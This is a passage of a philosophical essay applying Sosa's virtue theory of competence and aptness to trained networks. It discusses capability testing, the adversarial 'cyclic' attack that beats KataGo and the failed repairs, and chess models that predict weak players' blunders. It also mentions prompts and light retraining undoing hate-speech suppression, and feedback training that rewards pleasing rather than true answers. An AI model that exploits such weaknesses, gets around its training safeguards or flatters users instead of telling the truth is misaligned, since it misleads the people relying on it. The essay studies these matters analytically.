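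The comparison is helpful, but desires show themselves in many ways besides purposive behaviour. Someone who badly wants a job may daydream about it and tremble at the interview, so the climber's nerves might manifest his desire too. Hyman can restrict the account to purposive manifestations, but we wanted to know whether the climber let go purposively in the first place. Frankie is an even harder case, because his swing manifests a desire to hit a home run just as clearly as a professional's does. Hyman's relation therefore can't distinguish skill from luck unless we also have an account of ability.

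Susanne Mantel uses competence to explain what it is to act for a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of an action. Field (2019), in a *Book Review*, quotes her view that such an action "manifests the agent's normative competence with respect to that reason". Littlejohn, in a review of Mantel's *Determined by Reasons*, illustrates this with Agnes, who has promised to make breakfast and butters the toast. Agnes acts for the reason that she promised if she exercises three sub-competences. Her belief that she promised must manifest a competence to form accurate beliefs. Her motivation must manifest a competence to be moved to do what such facts favour. Her buttering the toast must manifest a competence to do what she is motivated to do.

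Mantel holds that the climber's letting go does not manifest the right dispositions. Her sub-competences can also help locate the fault, though Davidson's climber is a poor example because he has no good reason to drop a man. Suppose instead that the other man has reached a ledge and shouts to the climber to let go of the rope. The climber hears him correctly and wants to let go, but the shout also alarms him, and the alarm makes his hands open. He has formed his belief and motivation competently. The fault lies in the execution, because his hands did not open through his ability to release a rope when he wants to.

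Mantel uses the manifestation relation at every step, so she doesn't explain what it is. Davidson had already noticed that adding steps creates more places where deviance can occur. But a single step can be easier to judge than a whole performance, and with this method we at least know where to look.

We also have to decide how well each step must go. Mantel doesn't require every intermediate belief to be true, since a false belief can be close enough to the truth for the next step to work. Ward gives the example of someone who miscounts the people in a room as 31 and concludes, correctly, that there are about 30. Shepherd's example of Harriet, a high jumper who always sees the bar as higher than it is, is harder to accommodate. Because of her error, she jumps with more force and reliably clears the bar, and she would do worse if she saw it accurately. Mantel's account is about acting for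 normative reasons, but if we applied her checks to every performance, Harriet would fail at the first step, although she seems to clear the bar through skill.

The hardest case for Mantel's account is Littlejohn's example of a shopkeeper who gives correct change. The shopkeeper cares so much about appearing virtuous that he has become reliably disposed to do whatever the reasons favour. He correctly believes that he owes a customer money, is moved to pay it and pays it, but we would hardly think well of him for this. Mantel can answer that a disposition based on a desire for a good reputation isn't a normative competence. But then reliability is not enough for normative competence, and we must also know what the disposition is based on.

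### Is the match still an accident?

When someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that they do what they intended. David Horst argues that causal theories of action in general can't account for this. One way to see the worry is that causes don't usually resemble or represent their effects. If an intention is just another cause, then the fact that it caused a movement is separate from the fact that the movement matches it. A more detailed description of the causal route explains how the movement came about, but the match may still look like a coincidence. Horst proposes that an intention is a special kind of cause, which by its nature represents its effect.

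A competence theory can explain the link between skill and success better than the simple causal theory can. A good typist is disposed to type whichever word she intends to type. If what she types manifests this competence, its match with her intention is no coincidence, because the competence is a disposition to produce such matches.

This answer requires what the agent does to depend on what it intends. Shepherd's measure of control doesn't guarantee that, because he holds the plan fixed while varying the circumstances. The angel on the pin scores perfectly for its plan to fall, but it would also have fallen if it had intended to scratch its nose. John Bishop's test is more useful here because it requires that, over a wide enough range, the agent would have behaved differently if its intention had been different.

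But Bishop's test is also inadequate on its own. Erasmus Mayr imagines one man who can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, and another who can't but manages it once through a deviant causal chain. Neither man's ears would have moved without the intention, and neither man could have wiggled them faster or slower by intending to. Shepherd replies that only the first man could do it again. It seems best, then, to require both that the agent could repeat the success and that its behaviour depends on its intention as far as the ability allows, a combined test that the first man passes and the angel fails.

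In *What we know when we act*, Kearl (2023) draws on a tradition, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe, that distinguishes intentional actions by what the agent knows about them. He suggests that "ability-constituting knowledge" can help to explain how an agent's reasons non-deviantly cause and sustain behaviour. This is a natural way to answer Horst, since a belief that amounts to knowledge is not true by accident. But Sosa can't use knowledge to explain manifestation without circularity, because he defines knowledge in terms of manifestation. Shepherd also denies that intentional action requires knowledge, partly because of cases like Harriet's, in which a false belief helps to explain the success.

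### What an observer would have to find out

The accounts make different demands on anyone who wants to know whether a particular success was skilful.

| Proposed link | What an observer must find out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Unanalysed manifestation (Sosa) | Whether the performer has the competence, and whether this success manifests it | The performer's record, and then intuition about the case |
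| Control | What the performer's plan was, how often it succeeds as circumstances vary, and how often the route it took leads to success | Many trials, and enough of the causal route to recognise it again |
| Salience | Which cause stands out | The case, and the interests of the people discussing it |
| Best explanation of reliability | What makes the performer reliable, and whether this success came about in that way | The performer's inner workings as well as its record |
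| Manifested desire | What the performer wants, and whether its behaviour manifests that want | Its behaviour over time |
| Sub-competences | Whether it formed its belief, was motivated and carried out the action competently | A separate test of each step |

On any of these accounts, a record of successes is not enough to show that a particular success came from skill. Bill landed 82 darts within five inches of the bull's-eye. We can infer from this how good he is at getting that close, but not whether one of those darts bounced off another player's elbow. For that, we must know how the dart reached the board, and to apply Ward's analysis we must also know what makes Bill's ordinary throws reliable.

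Several of the accounts also assume that the performer has a mind of some kind. Shepherd's measure requires a plan-state, Hyman's account requires a desire, and Mantel's requires both beliefs and motivation. An observer who isn't sure whether a performer has any of these can record how often it produces a certain result, but can't yet call that figure a degree of control. Ward's analysis of manifestation requires only a disposition with a seat, so it applies to lightning as well as to archers.

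## Competence: what a trained network can reliably do, and under which conditions

Suppose a language model adds three-digit numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time, eight-digit numbers 60 per cent of the time and twenty-digit numbers 5 per cent of the time. Whether it has a competence for addition depends partly on the test conditions, such as how the request was worded, how much working the model could write out and whether it had a calculator. We can sort these conditions using Sosa's division of competence into skill, shape and situation.

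### Skill, shape and situation in a network

A good driver keeps her skill while she is asleep. In a network, the obvious candidate for the seat of skill is the weights together with the architecture. The driver's shape, such as being awake and sober, might correspond to the prompt, the rest of the context, the sampling settings and the amount of computation allowed. Her situation might correspond to the task, the tools and the surroundings.

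Sampling settings fit this scheme. A language model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and a separate procedure chooses a token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that for each digit of an eight-digit answer only the right digit and one wrong digit are serious candidates, and the right one scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 0.5, the procedure picks the right digit 98 per cent of the time and gets the whole answer right 86 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1 it gets the whole answer right 36 per cent of the time, and at 2 only 8 per cent. The weights and scores are the same at every temperature, so at a high temperature the model, like the drunk archer, still has its skill but can't use it.

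What a network can reliably do depends partly on how much computation it can use. A model that writes out its working before answering does more computation than one that must answer at once, and this can improve its answers, much as scrap paper and extra time help an exam candidate.

Prompts are harder to classify as skill, shape or situation. "Add these two numbers" sets the task, so it seems to belong to the situation. "Work column by column" is more like advice that gets someone into good shape. Twenty worked examples resemble practice, which Sosa counts under skill, but they leave the weights unchanged and their effect ends with the conversation. An archer's training, condition and surroundings are easy to tell apart, whereas everything except a language model's training can arrive as text in the same context.

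Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that a fair comparison of models gives each one the prompts that suit it best, because the same prompt may hinder one model and help another. They contrast this with HELM, a framework for testing language models, whose developers gave every model the same prompts because they saw prompts as part of how users behave. In Sosa's terms, Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as shape, while HELM's developers treat it as situation.

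### What has the competence?

To sort conditions in this way, we also need to know what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, that is, with the mathematical function that turns a list of tokens into a list of scores. They count everything else as background conditions, including the sampling procedure, the prompt and even the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, because people who test models vary these things and still attribute the results to the same model. If testers always hold a feature fixed, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin admit that this choice is largely a convention and should be judged by its usefulness.

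But the function alone never answers a question. One might instead attribute the competence to a single running conversation, which includes the request and whatever the user has explained so far. If a user teaches the model a new notation, that conversation gains an ability that thousands of others running on the same weights lack. However, this ability ends with the conversation, and skills in Sosa's sense are supposed to last.

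The third candidate is the model together with its tools. If we connect our model to a calculator, the combined system may get nearly every twenty-digit sum right. Attachments can also take abilities away. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model with the filter can't produce such outputs. But they hold that the model itself keeps its general ability, which the filter masks as packing material masks a glass's fragility.

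The Go program KataGo combines a network with a search procedure that looks ahead through possible continuations. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They estimate that the network alone plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With enough search, the program is far better than any human in ordinary play, so the superhuman competence belongs to the network and the search together.

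Sosa's requirement that a competence have its basis in the agent helps identify what has the competence. If a calculator does the adding, then the competence to add twenty-digit numbers belongs to a system that includes the calculator, and the network is only competent to use one. This seems better than relying on convention, since the weights still wouldn't do the adding even if we always tested the model with a calculator. But the requirement doesn't settle whether an ability picked up in conversation belongs to the weights or to the conversation, because the ability depends on both the weights and the text.

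### Reliable success if the model "tried"

Harding and Sharadin begin with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could produce any correct answer by chance, so one success shows very little. Perhaps, then, a model can do something if it does so reliably under some background conditions. They think most people who work on machine learning implicitly hold this view.

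Harding and Sharadin deny that right answers are enough to show that a model can do a task, because it can produce them while doing something else. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. They therefore propose that a model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at that task. They call being directed at a task "trying", but don't claim that the model is trying in any richer sense.

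They also propose a behavioural test for it, which has two parts:

- The output should change when we change the input in a way that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24.
- The output should stay the same when we change the input in a way that doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" instead of "+".

The model told to output 57 fails the first part of the test. If the user had asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the model might also have output 57, but it would probably have failed the second part. To find out whether a model can add, we give it many sums under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test, and see how often the rest are right. If the model is reliably right under at least one set of conditions, it can add.

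Harding and Sharadin admit that the test can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. Its second part also can't be applied to some tasks, such as translation, because almost any change to the input matters. They suggest that we will sometimes have to examine the computation inside the model.

The test may also discard real failures. Suppose our model attempts 1,000 twenty-digit sums and gets 50 right. In 900 of the 950 failures, it gives a different wrong answer when we write "plus" instead of "+", while its other answers stay the same. The test implies that the model wasn't trying in those 900 cases, but it seems more natural to say that it was adding badly. Discarding them leaves 100 outputs, half of them right, which raises the success rate from 5 to 50 per cent.

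Harding and Sharadin warn that the result is less trustworthy when the model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions. They also allow that a model can try and fail, and say that theirs is only one possible test. We could also check whether the wrong answers are near misses. If most of them are off by a single missed carry, a good explanation is that the model is directed at addition, even if the wrong answers change with the wording.

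### Revealing an ability and creating one

Suppose we tell our model to work column by column, and its success rate on twenty-digit sums rises from 5 to 90 per cent. The instruction doesn't explain how to add two digits or carry a one, so the model must get this from its weights. The instruction therefore seems to have revealed a competence that the earlier conditions had masked. If the prompt had contained the answer, a correct response would have shown only that the model can copy.

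Harding and Sharadin's analysis helps explain what different prompts do. Putting a few solved examples before a question often gets the model to do the intended task. Asking for intermediate steps makes the model more likely to succeed when it is already doing that task.

Their analysis attributes too much competence to a model, though, when a prompt teaches it something new. Suppose we invent an arithmetical operation, explain it in the prompt, and find that the model then performs it reliably. The model succeeds under some background conditions when it "tries", so the analysis implies that it could perform the operation all along. It seems better to say that the model could learn the operation but couldn't yet perform it, just as someone may be able to learn Finnish without being able to speak it. To tell whether a prompt reveals an ability or creates one, we should ask how much of the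 method the prompt supplies.

Further training raises the same question, but it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model, but they say that if very little training produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the old model already had it. The content of the training also matters. If a model becomes good at twenty-digit sums after training on a hundred three-digit sums, that training can hardly have taught it everything it needed, whereas training on a million twenty-digit sums may well have.

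Training can also make an ability harder to elicit. For example, developers use people's preferences between outputs to train models not to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly leaves the ability in place and makes the model "try" less often. It changes the weights relatively little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and some prompts get around it.

But if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could elicit hate speech, we would want to say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the analysis could also require a practically available action through which the model would succeed. An action is more available the more likely the model is to produce outputs that count as performing it. With this addition, training removes the ability only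 if it works perfectly, and otherwise makes the ability less available.

### Which sums count?

Given the three success rates, how good the model is at addition overall depends on how often each kind of sum comes up.

| Sums the model receives | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| A shop's till: 98% three-digit, 2% eight-digit | 98.2% |
| A large firm's accounts: 50% three-digit, 45% eight-digit, 5% twenty-digit | 76.8% |
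| One third of each length | 54.7% |
| Pairs drawn at random from all numbers of up to twenty digits | About 5% |

The last row favours no particular user, but it is less neutral than it may look because twenty-digit numbers dominate it. Nine out of ten numbers in this range have exactly twenty digits, and 99 out of 100 pairs contain at least one of them. The 5 per cent figure assumes that the model does equally badly when only one of the numbers is that long. Without an upper limit, even longer numbers would dominate, and no human being would count as able to add either.

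The threshold is also a matter of choice. Sixty per cent accuracy is plenty for an archer but too low for an accountant doing sums. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) avoids setting a threshold by treating capability as a matter of degree and measuring it by a failure rate. However, we still have to choose what to test. Our model's failure rate is 1.8 per cent at the till and about 95 per cent on the random pairs.

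Harding and Sharadin accept that the right test often depends on where people will use the model. They imagine Kevin, who has memorised which vases in a certain collection are Ming and which are forgeries. He lacks the general ability to detect forgeries, but he could do the job well for an auctioneer who showed him only vases from that collection. Similarly, a shopkeeper can be right to say that our model can add, and an accountant right to say that it can't, provided each makes clear which sums they mean.

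This is close to Sosa's view that communities settle the normal conditions for driving according to their practical interests. It works well enough for deciding whether to use the model, but less well for deciding whether a particular success was apt. Suppose the model gets an eight-digit sum right. If we consider its competence for eight-digit sums, and 60 per cent is reliable enough, this success may manifest a competence. If we consider its record on the random pairs, it seems to have no competence to manifest, and the success looks like luck. But the computation was the same either way and, as with the basketball shot, whether it was skilful shouldn't depend on who is asking.

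Some facts about the model's range don't depend on anyone's interests. Suppose the model used a single method for all sums and had the same small, independent chance of a slip at each digit. A success rate of 99 per cent on three-digit numbers would then imply about 97 per cent on eight-digit numbers and 94 per cent on twenty-digit numbers. The actual rates are 60 and 5 per cent, so something other than the number of chances to slip must change with length. Perhaps the model has a method that fails beyond a certain length. If we found that length, we would have a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Ward's account also gives us a reason to look for the method, because it requires a success to come about in the way that best explains the agent's reliability. Human interests could still determine whether an ability with that boundary should be called "addition".

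Such a boundary may not match the range of the training data. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe models trained only on text in which verbs stood next to their subjects. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. In other cases, a model can do less reliably than its scores suggest. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, but that superficial changes to a task can make performance collapse. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, write that the best models still struggle with various reasoning tasks, although giving them more computation during use has brought significant improvements. Neither paper gives a single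 figure for the reliability of current systems, and any such figure would depend on the tasks chosen, as in the table.

### Strong Go programs and a strategy that beats them

The rules of Go settle which moves are legal and who has won, so there is less room to argue about what counts as a fair test. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but couldn't see the weights. It learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search.

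The first adversary beat KataGo's network, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained a new adversary against that program, and it learned a different strategy, known as the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

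The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. But one member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used cyclic attacks to beat several other strong programs.

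KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024; peer-reviewed version April 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

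The table gives the main results. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play by KataGo at 64 visits.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
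| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, positions from the two attacks above added | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
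| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. The other attacks in the table are all versions of the cyclic attack.

The repairs made the programs harder to beat at high levels of search, and training against any one fixed attack worked well and took fairly little compute. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research published online by FAR.AI, the institute that conducted it, the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. But no repair stopped newly trained adversaries. The most recent KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024,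 so we can't tell from these results how later versions would do.

### A missing competence or the edge of one?

One could say that KataGo has reached the limits of its competence, like the driver on sheet ice. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before them. The cyclic positions fall outside normal conditions if "normal" means what usually occurs.

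KataGo's failure is more serious than a driver's failure on ice, however, because ice defeats nearly every driver, whereas people find these positions easy. Tseng and colleagues say that novices can readily learn to defend against the attack. The positions are also legal, and a competitive Go player has to deal with any legal move. KataGo is more like a driver who handles motorways superbly but can't get around a certain kind of roundabout. It went years without facing these positions, but opponents now know how to create them.

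Bad shape alone does not explain KataGo's losses either. If search is part of its shape, 10 million visits per move should be more than enough, since that takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The original adversary still won 72 per cent of those games. Only the newly trained attack on the nine-round network fits that explanation well, since the attack's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when the program searched eight times as much.

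The fault seems to lie in the skill itself. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring. The activity differed sharply in a few places at one layer, and training on cyclic positions had changed the activity in the same places. KataGo's main developer suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails for large groups. The vision transformer results are evidence against the convolutional design being the cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training, since a program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent that exposes the mistake.

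A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might either have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or have so many faults that someone can always find another. The later experiments fit neither description perfectly. Most of the reliable attacks belong to the cyclic family, which suggests one large gap rather than many small ones. But training on some cyclic positions didn't protect KataGo against others that look much the same to a human player. The training seems to have created narrow new competences for handling particular kinds of ring, rather than revealed a general one.

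As with the swimmer who picked the right direction by chance, it helps to describe the performance more precisely. KataGo lacked a general competence to judge whether ring-shaped groups are safe, so it may have been lucky when it kept such a group alive. Its wins in ordinary games, where no ring was at stake, could still manifest a competence for nearly everything else in Go. This is why it can remain useful for analysing professional games even though an expert who knows how to exploit this weakness can beat it.

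## Aims: whether a trained network attempts anything

KataGo's aim seems obvious, because the rules of Go define winning and its training rewarded winning. A language model's aim is much less clear, and until we know what its output is supposed to achieve, we can't say whether the output is accurate, let alone apt.

### Functional and intentional aims

Schechter explains in *Aiming at Aptness* that Sosa recognises two sources of aims. A functional aim comes from the biological, psychological or social function of a performance. An intentional aim comes from the performer's intentions, which may be unconscious. Sosa calls a performance with an intentional aim an endeavour. Vision has a functional aim, and a birdwatcher searching a hedge for a wren has an intentional one as well.

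Sosa divides beliefs in the same way. We form functional beliefs without direct control, as when someone hears drops on the window and believes it is raining. A judgement is an endeavour, like a quiz contestant's attempt to answer correctly. Both kinds of belief can be apt.

Aptness doesn't require an intention. If a network had only functional aims, its outputs could still be apt, as accurate vision is. But they would not be intentional actions, since for Sosa an action is an apt intention and the network would have no intentions.

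This stretches the definition of competence, because eyes don't attempt anything. For functional aims, we have to replace "when one attempts it" with something like "when the system does the thing that has the function".

Sosa's standard for intention is higher. According to Schechter, Sosa holds that someone intends an outcome when they favour it on balance, have at least a minimal plan for attaining it, and are guided by this favouring as they carry out the plan. The definition has no explicit condition about consciousness or a brain, so it doesn't immediately exclude networks, but having a function is clearly not enough to meet it.

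### A blunder that is also a correct prediction

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes training two small language models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million chess games that people had played online. The models received only these records, not the rules, but the larger one learned to make legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time.

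Suppose we give such a model the record of a real game between two weak players, but leave out White's last move. White could have saved her queen with that move, but she left it where a knight could take it. The model outputs the same move. It has predicted the game correctly but chosen a bad chess move, so whether it succeeded depends on its aim.

One possible aim is to reduce prediction error, which is the training objective. By this standard the output succeeded. If we simplify by treating each move as a single token, and the model gave White's blunder a probability of 40 per cent, its error was −log 0.4, or about 0.92. A model that gave the blunder only 5 per cent would have an error of about 3, and training would adjust its weights to make the blunder more likely.

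However, the objective is part of the training algorithm. Nobody calculates an error when people use the model, and usually there is no actual next move for the output to match. The objective also scores the model's probabilities rather than the move it outputs. If sampling had picked the move that saves the queen, the model's probabilities would have been just as good. The objective explains how the model got its weights, but it doesn't follow that each output aims at low error.

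A network's aims might also come from its designers' purpose. A thermostat is supposed to keep a room at a certain temperature because somebody designed it to do so. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends this idea to language models, arguing that a model's outputs can be true or false because its designers intend it to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries. On this view, if an exact duplicate of the model came about by accident, its outputs would not state truths.

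On this view, whether the blunder counts as a success or a failure depends on who built the model and why. It would be a success if the designer wanted to imitate weak players, but a failure if the designer wanted a chess tutor. Karvonen wanted to study the models' internal representations, and that purpose doesn't determine whether the blunder was a success. Large models also have many designers, who may want different things. Designers can also fail, since intending a model to state truths doesn't ensure that anything in the model works towards stating them.

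Ruth Millikan's account of proper functions doesn't require a designer. Roughly, a thing's proper function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because they pump blood. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection, in which weights that reduce error tend to survive, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helped reduce error.

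The analogy with evolution is imperfect, because natural selection acts on a population of reproducing organisms, while training repeatedly adjusts a single network. But functions may not have to arise from a population. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can determine what counts as success.

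An account of this kind is more informative than the training objective because it can assign different functions to different parts of a network. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, Karvonen's larger model seems to have a part that tracks the board. Simple classifiers could read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity with 99.6 per cent accuracy. When Karvonen erased a piece from this internal board without changing the text, 92 per cent of the model's next moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41 per cent when he left the internal board alone. Tracking the board presumably helped the model predict moves, so training plausibly gave these internal states the function of representing the board. They would then have a functional aim much like that of vision, and they could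 achieve it aptly.

Karvonen's data included many games by ordinary players, and training rewarded the model for predicting their mistakes as well as their good moves, so on this account the blunder counts as a success. If the training games had all been between excellent players, predicting the next move and playing well would have almost coincided, and it would be hard to say which was the function.

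Later training can change what counts as a failure. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models to Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner before it was a toy. If a developer then trained our chess model by rewarding it for winning, the same blunder would count as a failure.

A function fixed by reward can also differ from the designers' purpose. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on human feedback rewards satisfying the user rather than telling the truth, because the people who rate answers prefer confident, comprehensive ones to "I don't know". He exaggerates when he writes that such feedback doesn't encode truth at all, since raters also mark down mistakes they notice. But if he is even partly right, a company that wants true answers can train a model whose function is to give pleasing ones.

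The goal might instead come from the prompt. The blunder is a failure if the prompt asks for White's best move, but a success if it asks what this player will do next. Most users would judge the output this way, but a request expresses the user's aim, which becomes the model's aim only if the model adopts it. Harding and Sharadin's test of "trying" is useful here because we can check whether the output changes appropriately when the request changes. Karvonen's models can't receive either request because their vocabulary contains only the 32 characters of chess notation. The closest thing they get to an instruction is the game so far.

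### Does the model represent a goal?

A chess coach pretending to be a beginner may see that the queen is in danger and leave it there because a beginner would. The coach represents a goal and chooses the move that serves it. If a model did the same, we would have much better reason to say that it attempts something.

Karvonen's larger chess model seems to have played below its ability after random openings because it was predicting the moves of players who looked weak. It normally scored about 70 per cent against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, but 17 per cent when each game began with 20 random moves. The model seems to estimate how good the players are. A classifier that used its internal activity could tell weak players (Elo ratings below 1550) from strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. The classifier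 labelled 99.4 per cent of the games with random openings as the work of weak players. When Karvonen added the average difference in internal activity between strong and weak players' games to the model's activity, its score after random openings rose to 43 per cent.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make in a given position. They collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They then tested whether simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

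In these positions, Maia-2 chose the best move only 14 per cent of the time at ratings below 1200. When Jiao and colleagues retrained just its last layer on the right answers, this rose to 83 per cent, though some of the improvement may come from what it learned during retraining. They also amplified internal features connected with the relevant concepts, without retraining the network, which raised the figure from 14 to 43 per cent. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16. Maia-2's blunders in these positions are therefore not due simply to missing information about the threats.

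Maia-2 can have information about a threat without having found the best move and rejected it, so that information doesn't show that it blunders on purpose. Karvonen's model represents the players as weak, which is a fact about them rather than a goal. Maia-2's rating input is more like a goal, since it determines whose moves the network should match, but a thermostat's dial sets a target in the same way. Sosa's definition of intention requires at least a minimal plan, and neither network seems to have one for matching a player. The evidence therefore supports attributing functional aims to both networks, but not intentional ones.

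### Ohlhorst's two options

Even if many networks have only functional aims, they might still have virtues, in the broad sense of excellent dispositions. Ohlhorst's *Virtues for AI* starts from the standard distinction between reliabilist and responsibilist virtues. A reliabilist virtue is a disposition that reliably produces something good, as good eyesight produces true beliefs. A responsibilist virtue, such as intellectual humility, also requires good motivation. Many philosophers doubt that AI systems are agents, and a system that isn't an agent can't have good motives.

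Ohlhorst describes two ways to respond. The conservative option is to grant AI systems only reliabilist virtues, which don't require agency, until there are systems that we can seriously call agents. The liberal option is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that even simple systems may have a little of it. Ohlhorst thinks a few systems already qualify if agency requires only a limited ability to weigh reasons before deciding. His example is LIDA, a design that imitates human decision making.

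Ohlhorst thinks language models have a linguistic goal, so that at best they have the virtue of reliably producing plausible text. He compares such virtues to the sharpness of a knife. His view of their goal fits a model trained only to predict text, but it fits less well after training that rewards correct answers. His claim that machine learning models can't plan or really solve problems is out of date, given the results on advanced mathematics and programming that Millière and Buckner report.

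The conservative option follows naturally from Sosa's distinction, which allows apt performances without agency. Its weakness is that it needs a criterion for when a system can "seriously" be called an agent. The liberal option avoids a sharp boundary, but without an account of what agency is, we might grant a little agency to thermostats. We can easily combine the two by attributing functional virtues to any system with a function and a reliable disposition to fulfil it, and then asking to what extent the system also does what agents with intentions do.

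Ohlhorst also suggests that a system might have a virtue for something that nobody designed, trained or used it to do, such as classifying minerals. This seems too generous if a virtue is supposed to give a performance its aim. A stone may be well suited to propping a door open, but it doesn't fail at anything if nobody uses it that way.

### Knowledge and the motive of truth

For knowledge, the relevant aim is truth. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts several philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Under its virtue-based definition, which is closer to Linda Zagzebski's than to Sosa's, a model knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, the model believes *p*, and its cause for believing *p* is "motivated only by truthfulness". The paper counts a model as believing *p* when it gives *p* high confidence relative to the alternatives.

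Fierro and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to test the condition about motivation. They suggest tracing an answer to the training text it came from and checking whether the model's internal activity distinguishes reliable text from unreliable text. They also suggest looking for different internal mechanisms for recalling facts and for guessing.

Although informative, these tests would not reveal a motive. Karvonen's model can distinguish strong players from weak ones, and it apparently uses this ability to predict the weak players' mistakes. A language model could likewise recognise unreliable text and continue it with suitable falsehoods. To get closer to a motive, we would have to show that the model uses the distinction to favour true answers, even when a false answer would be more likely in the context or more pleasing to the user.

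The word "only" makes the condition harder still to meet. Training on text rewards true continuations when the text is true and false ones when it isn't, and human feedback rewards truth alongside other qualities, so several influences probably contribute to any true answer. People would often fail the condition too. A historian who investigates a question both out of curiosity and because she wants a promotion can still know the answer. Sosa's account is less demanding, because a belief with the functional aim of truth can be apt whatever else influenced it.

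Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Is knowledge belief that comes from intellectual virtue? | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Is knowledge justified true belief? | 47% agree | 57% agree |
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
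| Could language models know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

Fierro and colleagues think the two groups disagree about language models because they prefer slightly different definitions of knowledge. Some of the survey's results support this, since 52 per cent of the computer scientists accepted that knowledge is simply true belief, while 49 per cent of the philosophers rejected it. But the groups supported the virtue-based definition at similar rates, so they may also disagree about what models are like or what would count as an intellectual virtue in one. The survey is small, and its answers about current models concern those of 2024.

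### Do current agents have intentions?

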